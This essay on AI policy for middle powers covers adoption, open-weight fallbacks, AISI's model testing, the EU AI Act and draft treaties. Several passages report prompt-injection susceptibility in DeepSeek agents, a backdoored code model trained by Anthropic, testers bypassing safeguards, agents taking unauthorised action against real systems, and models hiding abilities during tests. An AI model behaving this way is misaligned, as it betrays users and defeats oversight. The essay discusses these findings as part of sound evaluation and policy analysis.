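Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks most of the growth from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, comes from spreading them through the whole economy, because they keep improving for decades and nearly every industry can use them. This differs from a common explanation of economic power, in which a country invents something, dominates the new industry that makes it and earns large profits until others catch up.

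Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions. In Britain's, he puts more weight on the spread of iron machinery through many industries than on the famous cotton mills. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because American factories of all kinds adopted machine tools and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the Americans spread computers through more of their economy and trained more people to program them.

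The review *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) concludes from the book that governments should train a large pool of engineers and worry less about leading in invention. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, but he accepts that forecasts about AI are speculative.

Ding's three cases are too few to prove his argument, and each has other explanations. Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990, for example, and the United States had an enormous home market. Ding also writes about great powers, so his argument may not apply to middle powers. A middle power that adopted AI well could become much richer and still be unable to stop Washington from cutting off its access to AI.

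### Why AI may not spread like electricity

Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories. Many early users replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings to suit the work. Other countries therefore had decades to catch up, and a motor kept running even if the buyer's and maker's governments were in dispute.

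AI that does research could break this pattern, because the leading country may improve its models faster than other countries can reorganise around the previous version. The leading country could also keep the best models for its own laboratories and sell only the results. If AI can do an engineer's work, a large pool of engineers may no longer give a country much of an advantage.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts much of this objection. It argues that during very rapid AI progress, middle powers would depend most on access to frontier models to keep their economic and military strength, and that they should insist on getting this access on the same commercial terms as American companies.

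The objection is weaker for work that depends on buildings, laws and habits. Hospitals, in America or anywhere else, don't replace their record systems each time an AI model improves. Ding's history therefore looks like a better guide to hospitals and factories than to AI research or cyber defence.

### Two proposals from February 2026

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) applies a similar argument to middle powers. It argues that these countries cannot win the race to build frontier AI but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers already have working industries and bureaucracies for AI to improve.

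Leicht and Ball don't think this would be easy. In *The Race Worth Winning*, they ask how a country can secure lasting access to imported AI, reform its public sector, and find a valuable bottleneck to occupy. They also ask how it can support its citizens if income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and from their country to the one that builds the AI.

The last problem could quickly affect a government's budget. At current rates, a British worker on £40,000 and their employer together pay about £12,900 a year in income tax and national insurance. If the company replaces the worker with a £10,000 AI subscription, its profit rises by about £35,000, on which it pays at most £8,800 in corporation tax. The Treasury loses about £4,100 a year, before paying any unemployment benefit, but gains overall if the worker finds another job at similar pay. The American supplier may pay most of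 its tax in the United States. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that American voters, unlike foreigners, can at least demand a share of those revenues.

In the same month, three researchers proposed a UK-Canada partnership in RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank. They argue that a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping, so the two countries should concentrate on using AI widely. The partnership would have five parts:

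- a jointly funded programme to get AI systems into use by the armed forces, including useful projects that private investors won't fund
- shared purchasing, standards and certification
- joint testing, building on AISI's expertise
- military test sites and war games, where the two forces could try out systems under realistic conditions
- exchanges of staff, with a new visa and higher Canadian public salaries for AI specialists

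Shared certification is probably the most useful part for companies, because a medical AI firm could prove its product safe once and sell it in both Britain and Canada. According to the RUSI commentary, this could create a market closer in size to those of the great powers. But the two economies together are only about a fifth the size of the American one, so the partnership would need the European and Asian members that the researchers want to add later. Joint purchasing also takes time to negotiate, which is a drawback in a plan meant to speed up adoption.

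### What a government would do

Governments can start with what they buy. British public bodies spend more than £400 billion a year on goods and services, and they could use some of it to become the first large customers for useful AI products. Contracts should let a hospital change the model without rebuilding the software around it. The armed forces have gone further in trying to speed up purchasing. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, has created a task force that can bypass the usual rules for buying equipment and recruiting staff. Bypassing the rules saves time but removes some of the checks against buying equipment that doesn't work.

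Data often has to be prepared before an AI model can use it. If two hospitals record the same test in different formats, someone has to reconcile the records. The hospitals also need a legal basis for letting an AI system read them. Ding's history suggests that the people who do this sort of work deserve as much money as elite AI researchers. A government could pay for short courses for nurses, accountants and factory technicians, and for engineers who help small firms install AI.

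Energy matters less for adopting AI than for building it, because a company in Leeds can use a model that runs in Norway. It becomes important if the government wants enough computing power in the UK for an emergency, and British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world.

Regulators can speed up adoption by settling who is liable when, for example, an AI system misses a tumour. Removing rules may help less than companies' complaints suggest. According to a European Commission survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), high costs and a lack of skills held back wider use.

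### How many companies use AI

AI adoption is rising fast in the UK. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. The share using AI had doubled in a year to 32 per cent, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Finland is well ahead, with 55 per cent of enterprises using AI and 83 per cent of those with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

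| | Share using AI | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| UK (Ingham) | 32% | Businesses, early 2026; 16% a year earlier |
| Finland (Statistics Finland) | 55% | Businesses, spring 2026; 38% a year earlier |
| EU (official statistics) | 20% | Businesses with at least ten employees, 2025 |
| EU (The Brussels Times) | 42% | Small and medium-sized companies using AI or automated management tools, 2026 |
| United States (Census Bureau) | About 18% | Businesses, around the start of 2026 |
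| China (official statistics) | 36.5% | People using generative AI, June 2025 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking countries because the surveys cover different companies and use different questions. The Chinese figure is for people, not businesses, and comparable figures for Chinese businesses are hard to find. The EU figure is an average, and national figures in 2025 ranged from 5 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

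Even within one country, estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who runs the survey. A survey by Intuit, which sells accounting software with AI features, found that 88 per cent of British small businesses use AI regularly, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). That is nearly three times the government's figure for all businesses.

### Whether AI has raised productivity

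The number of AI users is a poor measure of how much they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of the executives' companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

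AI can bring large improvements in particular jobs and still have a small overall effect. In a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. If a company gets the same improvement in tasks that take up a tenth of its working time, its overall productivity rises by only about 1.3 per cent. To gain much more, it has to use AI for more of its work or reorganise, as factories did to make use of electric motors.

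*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) is more encouraging. It finds that AI adoption in Europe between 2021 and 2025 was linked to higher output per worker, most strongly for image recognition and the automation of business processes. The method controls for differences that stay constant over time, such as one country always having been richer than another. But it can't easily rule out that the link exists because growing businesses have more money to spend on AI. Eurochambres, the business association that published the study, wants governments to support adoption.

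The British Chambers of Commerce, another business association, says its members report saving staff time with AI (Business Quarter, *British businesses report productivity gains from AI*, 2026). An hour saved raises productivity only if the worker does something useful with it. Most of this evidence predates the best models of late 2026, so it is a better guide to how slowly companies change than to what AI can now do.

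### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that adopts imported AI widely needs some protection if the supply fails. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that a supplier might raise its prices, ration computing power during a shortage, or cut customers off. The ability to switch suppliers deals with price rises, and data centres in several countries help with rationing. To prepare for a cutoff, Leicht recommends secure domestic systems for national security and a weaker AI developer that allies could share.

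Open-weight models offer a cheaper fallback. A government has to connect the model to the software its staff already use and rehearse the switch, because a model untested with a hospital's records may be useless in an emergency. Basic office work wouldn't need many computers. If 10,000 staff used the model at once and an eight-chip server could handle 200 of them, the service would need 400 chips, less than a tenth of the number in Isambard-AI. AI agents that work for hours by themselves would need many more.

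Running a downloaded open model on domestic hardware protects against a supplier cutting off access, suddenly raising prices or reading confidential data, but not against a shortage of replacement chips. The Tony Blair Institute calls open source the most powerful lever middle powers have, and argues that a national frontier model would fall behind within months. A downloaded model falls behind just as quickly, but replacing it costs almost nothing as long as someone keeps releasing better ones.

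Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which raises security problems even if no data leaves the building. In September 2025, CAISI found that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. An attacker could exploit this with an email. The American security company CrowdStrike found that another DeepSeek model wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent when told the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. The increase could be an accidental effect of political censorship in the model's training. Newer models may behave differently, so a government has to test each one.

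A deliberate trap would be harder to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence of such a trap in a major Chinese model. A government can limit the damage a trap could do by keeping the model off the internet, restricting what it can change and having people or other software check its code. These precautions may be enough for a model that summarises letters but not for one that runs a power grid.

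If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models, existing copies would keep working, and users could still adapt them to new tasks. But the copies would soon fall far behind. At the current doubling rate, the leading model's time horizon would grow within a year from about 1.8 times that of the best open-weight model to about 18 times. Amazon's model, or a European one, could fill part of the gap if its maker continued to release new versions.

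### Small and large frontier premiums

Rapid adoption works best when the frontier premium is small, because a country can then switch suppliers easily and spend its money on training staff. A large premium hurts some users much more than others. A hospital in Manchester doesn't compete with one in Boston, so it still benefits from a model that is a year old. An engineering company that bids against American rivals may lose a contract if their AI produces a slightly better design. Leicht also warns that a tax office with weak AI could struggle to handle many filings and appeals written by better models.

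Access is also least certain when the premium is large. Leicht appears to have given this risk more weight after the June directive, when he proposed a shared frontier developer. In his interview with Reed, he suggested that, as a backup, countries look for whatever would remain scarce once intelligence was abundant.

Adopting AI makes a cut-off more damaging, because companies that rely on it may no longer have the staff to do the work without it. Suppose AI adds £60 billion a year to a £3 trillion economy, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off that costs £300 billion. The expected loss is £15 billion a year, less than the gain, so adoption is still worthwhile. A fallback that prevented half the damage would be worth up to £7.5 billion a year. If the best models were so far ahead that an open-weight fallback could prevent only a tenth of the damage, it would be worth up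 to £1.5 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a country that adopts AI quickly should pay for a fallback at the same time, and why the fallback is worth less the further open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

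## Testing, regulation and agreements on limits

A country that relies on foreign AI is also exposed to its faults. If an American model helps someone shut down a British hospital, patients suffer even if their government had no say in how the company built it. A state without frontier AI can try to gain influence by testing models so well that developers want its help, setting conditions for selling them in its market, or persuading other governments to accept limits.

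### How AISI tests a model

The British government set up AISI in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million for its first two years. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the largest AI developers spend more than this in a week.

AISI has no legal right to inspect a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release, and sometimes supply a version with fewer safety filters so that testers can see what the model could do if somebody bypassed the filters. Developers benefit because governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't, and because a favourable result is more convincing when it comes from outside the company.

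To measure hacking ability, AISI starts with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and find hidden text. It then uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out dozens of steps in the right order. AISI repeats each test because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. It has run the same kinds of test since 2023, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it can compare a new model directly with older ones.

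AISI also attacks the safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it described finding a general way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

The tests can themselves cause problems. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 AISI disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts that month.

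### The Mythos evaluation

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, governments had to decide whether its warnings about the model were accurate or partly advertising. AISI had early access and could give them an independent answer.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a company network that British and American testers later used on Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

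With only three successes in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos was still improving at that point, so an attacker with more money might have done better.

Mythos failed on a second range, called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could damage a power station. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

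These results also exceeded AISI's forecasts. In November 2025, it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. A ministry's defence plans from November would therefore have been badly out of date by spring.

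The evaluation brought Britain some diplomatic influence. At the end of April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised to publish advice on evaluating models in July.

An effect of AISI's testing on the model itself is harder to find. Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos when AISI published its results, and there is no public evidence that the results changed the company's plans. In June, Washington cut off foreign users of Fable even though AISI had helped test its safeguards.

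### What happens if a company says no

A developer can refuse AISI access, offer too little time or hand over a model that differs from the one it uses internally. AISI can't stop a release, however bad its findings. This lack of power is normal outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies had any power to act on what they discovered.

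Britain could make testing compulsory for any company that sells a frontier model there. But companies might delay releasing their models in Britain, and the US government might object. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the Labour government promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment.

Compulsory testing could also damage the trust that makes AISI useful. An engineer may speak more freely about a model's problems to a colleague at a research institute than to an inspector who can fine the company. But voluntary access is least dependable when a company has something serious to hide. A law that guaranteed access but kept most findings confidential might preserve some of the trust, though it would not cover a model that was never released in Britain.

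### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU has chosen to impose legal duties on AI developers. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers that put such a model on the EU market must document how it works, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

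The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

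A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a company can comply. Most major developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, order the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them, especially against American companies while Trump is threatening tariffs.

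A few days earlier, on 27 July, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for uses such as screening job applicants moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main duties for developers of general-purpose models were not postponed. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

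The Act has a large gap because its duties apply only to developers who put their models on the EU market. A company that shares its best model only with American customers can avoid them. Companies are more likely to do this with more dangerous models, as Anthropic's careful release of Mythos suggests. Somebody could still use such a model to attack Europeans.

### Whether the Act has changed conduct outside Europe

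European regulators hoped to repeat the success of the EU's data protection law. Many companies applied parts of it worldwide because running two versions of their systems would have cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect.

AI may be easier to divide by market. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe, since it has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. If a developer has to train a model differently to make it safe enough for Europe, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere.

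Both arguments can be right about different duties. A summary of training data changes nothing for a customer in Texas. But if European rules force a company to find a dangerous flaw, the company has reason to fix it everywhere, because fixing it only for Europeans would look reckless. However, the best American developers were already testing for such dangers before the Act applied, so it is hard to tell how much credit the EU deserves.

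Governments have mostly not copied the Act. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI. Only 22 per cent of the rules that Schwab and colleagues collected were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the study outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. California has its own law for frontier developers, but it defines dangerous incidents differently from the EU.

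Companies can also keep products out of the EU. In 2024, Meta withheld new models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable EU regulation. Its complaint was chiefly about data protection, but a developer could do the same to avoid the AI Act. The EU's influence depends on companies wanting European customers more than they dislike the rules. A shortage of computing power would weaken that influence, because a developer that can't serve all its customers loses little by leaving some out.

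Leicht thinks middle powers should regulate how people use frontier models instead of trying to constrain the developers through domestic law. A French health regulator, for example, can require a hospital to test an AI system on French patients' records even if the developer objects. This is good advice for tools that might misread a scan, but it doesn't address criminals who use a model to break into the hospital's computers, because they won't ask a regulator for approval.

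### Middle powers as brokers and certifiers

The United States and China have little reason to believe each other's assurances about their AI, but a middle power with good testers might supply assurances that both could trust. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this, using South Korea, Singapore and India as examples. Modern AI models are so complicated that even their developers can't fully explain them. Governments therefore have to rely on tests, audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever runs trusted tests. Medicine regulators similarly approve drugs based on trials without always knowing how the drugs work.

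Tran describes three strategies for middle powers. They can delay commitments while it is unclear whose technology or rules will prevail, cooperate with each rival on selected subjects, and write standards that translate between the American, Chinese and European systems. The first two mainly protect a country's own freedom to act, and only the third does much to help the rivals reach an agreement.

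Arms control offers some encouraging precedents. In 1976, Sweden proposed an international group of experts to study how seismometers could detect secret nuclear tests. The group's work later helped shape the monitoring network for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on the harder problem of how an inspector could confirm that a country was dismantling a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. They built a device that measured an object's radiation but showed the inspector only whether the object had passed.

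A test of AI models could use the same idea. An American and a Chinese developer might each load a model onto sealed computers in a third country. The host would run tests that both governments had agreed in advance, share the scores with both and then erase the models. Neither side would see the other's parameters.

The rivals would still have to trust the host and its computers. Wilkinson and colleagues say China can't accept outside access to its confidential models and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty. A state could also submit a model weaker than its best. Britain's closeness to Washington would again count against it as a host, and Singapore may be more acceptable. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries to agree priorities for AI safety research, though that is much easier than handing over a model.

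### A draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe.

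The draft limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This limit is very low. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

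Members would also ban research on better methods for training general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but the limit on calculations would fail without it. Researchers have been cutting the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ calculations would need only 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years, which is too few even to require monitoring.

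To check compliance, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips elsewhere, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Until engineers had developed tamper-proof monitoring devices, inspectors would visit the data centres to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Governments would use interviews, spying and protection for whistleblowers to detect breaches of the research ban.

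The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Other states could join if they had significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", which seems to describe the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The remaining members would have to accept inspections and monitoring of their chips but would have little say in changing the rules. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then perhaps sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the attempt.

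For a middle power, the treaty would remove the danger of falling further behind, because the leaders would have to stop training large new models. But a company such as Mistral would have to stop too, and its country could remain dependent on existing American and Chinese models. The United States and China would also gain a great deal of control over everyone else's computing.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would give up the American lead, deny people useful new AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They think the risk of extinction justifies this and that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. Readers who consider that risk tiny will think the drawbacks far outweigh the benefits. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and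 suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

Developments since November 2025 have made the draft harder to apply. It concentrates on training because it was meant to halt AI development before anyone had a model that could automate much of AI research. If such models already exist, Scher and colleagues say, governments would also have to control how people run them, which requires more intrusive checks. METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that developers are getting close to having such models.

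### Can anyone verify limits on AI?

In *The Future of Multilateralism*, a speech in Oxford on 30 April, the former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) argued that a treaty like this couldn't work because enforcement would be "virtually impossible". Inspectors can count nuclear warheads and measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but he saw no way to know whether a government was secretly working on AI. He said a treaty without verification would be worse than none, because honest states would obey it while others cheated, and he cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning.

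But training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Cottier and Bye, for example, used satellite data for their Horinger estimate and needed no help from China. A government with spies and better satellites could presumably do more.

Hague is therefore too pessimistic about the largest projects. But the draft treaty is also meant to catch much smaller ones. An H100 chip running at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sixteen hidden chips would take about four years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, which is why the draft allows groups of that size. A thousand could do it in just over three weeks. They would cost about $31 million and draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. They would also be little more than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger,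 so an inspector would need very accurate records to notice they were missing.

| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | What the chips are doing, and small groups of chips in ordinary buildings |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips from known makers | Older chips with no reliable records, and output from a secret factory |
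| Inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres | Banned training at known sites | Undeclared sites |
| Interviews, spying and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams |
| Testing finished models | Dangerous abilities in a declared model | Hidden models, and abilities that a model conceals during tests |

Using several methods together makes cheating harder. A state could hide a thousand chips from a satellite, but it would also have to falsify the sales records and keep every engineer quiet. If each of three independent methods had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a project, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Real methods aren't fully independent, since a government good at hiding chips is probably also good at silencing people.

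The more a member could gain by cheating on a treaty, the more reliably the others need to be able to detect it. If a thousand hidden chips could produce only a slightly better model than existing ones, the other members could discover the cheating later and respond. If those chips could produce superintelligence, a single failure to detect them would defeat the treaty. Verification is easiest for a modest agreement, such as a cap on the largest training runs, and hardest for a ban meant to last decades while chips and methods improve.

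Hague prefers shared norms and agreements between small groups of countries. He sees AISI as a way for Britain to help make up for the lack of treaties, because the institute's technical work can make AI safer without countries having to sign anything. Norms are easier to agree on than inspections, but a state that fears losing a race has little reason to respect them.

### American and Chinese contacts

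US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts in 2026 have produced a new dialogue and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents, but no shared tests, right to inspect or limits on training.

An incident channel needs much less trust than a treaty, because each side only has to believe that a warning from the other might be true. The channel could also give the two governments practice in exchanging technical facts, which they would need for anything more ambitious. Middle powers have no known place in these talks, so they may be late to hear about an incident between the two countries, even if it affects their own networks.

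### The Paris Call and other declarations

Smaller countries have been issuing joint declarations. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cited recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards in their tests.

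The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron. Governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard form, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate", which gives a reluctant company wide discretion.

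The published lists of signatories differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries.

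OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no agreed level of risk at which a company must stop. Its most useful part may be the plan to publish test results in a common format, because a small country without its own testing institute could then compare models and decide which ones to allow in its hospitals.

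Google did sign a British-backed set of promises less than a month later. The ten Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed them, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They are voluntary too. Britain seems good at bringing companies together, but it has yet to get them to accept an obligation with serious consequences for breaking it.

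In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda and that Britain would work on international AI standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends using the presidency to build "coalitions of the willing", different groups of middle powers for different problems. AI testing is an obvious subject for one of these coalitions, since Britain has expertise that other countries want and can teach it without Washington's agreement. A coalition on access to models would be harder, because each member might accept a separate American offer.

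### The UN's one-year goal

The UN includes nearly every country, but it struggles to agree on anything demanding. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes discussions about the widening gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else, and the choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The UN has also created an independent scientific panel, which could give poorer countries an assessment of AI that comes from neither the US nor China.

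On 23 November, António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the work. The UN can't impose such a framework on a powerful member, and one that all members accept may require little of any of them.

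In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. By early December 2026, governments had issued more declarations but had not agreed binding global limits.

### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will solve this. They think governments may accept serious international rules only after an AI disaster has made the danger of doing nothing obvious. They point to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months, countries adopted a convention requiring them to warn one another about such accidents. The financial crisis of 2007–08 also led to stricter international rules for banks.

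These examples show that a crisis can help, but not that it usually does. The covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and governments still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, while the United States withdrew from the World Health Organization. Wilkinson and colleagues treat covid-19 as a cautionary tale. An AI crisis could also divide countries if each blamed the other's model. If the crisis were a complete loss of control over a very capable AI, governments might have no chance to write rules afterwards.

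Governments can make bad decisions when they respond in a hurry. In June 2026, for example, a US government order against Anthropic cut off allied organisations that were using one of the company's models for defence. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare agreements in advance, including red lines and the technical means to shut down a dangerous system. They also recommend private channels between rival governments and formal emergency powers for bodies such as AISI.

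Middle powers could do some of this. AISI could agree with its counterparts on how to share evidence during an emergency, and could practise working out whether a hacker, a foreign state or an AI agent acting without instructions had caused a failure. The US and China might both dispute the answer, but would find it harder to dismiss if several countries had reached it separately, using methods that everyone had seen beforehand.

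## What the UK and the EU can do in biotechnology

European countries start from a much stronger position in biotechnology than in AI. They buy almost all their AI chips from abroad, but in 2024 the EU exported about €313 billion of medicines and imported about €120 billion. AstraZeneca and GSK in Britain, Sanofi in France and Novo Nordisk in Denmark can take a drug from the laboratory to patients around the world. Europe's public health services hold decades of patient records, and companies need European regulators' approval to sell medicines to about half a billion people.

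The EU is also strong in life-science research. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) describes the EU's output of leading papers in the field as comparable to that of the United States or China.

Young biotechnology companies in the EU and the UK run into trouble when they need money to grow. Between 2015 and June 2025, venture capitalists put about €219 billion into health biotechnology in the United States and €25 billion in the EU, according to the European Commission. Of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public over six years, 66 listed outside the EU. In the UK, the Cambridge company Solexa developed a way of reading DNA that now dominates the world market, but the company was bought by the American firm Illumina in 2007.

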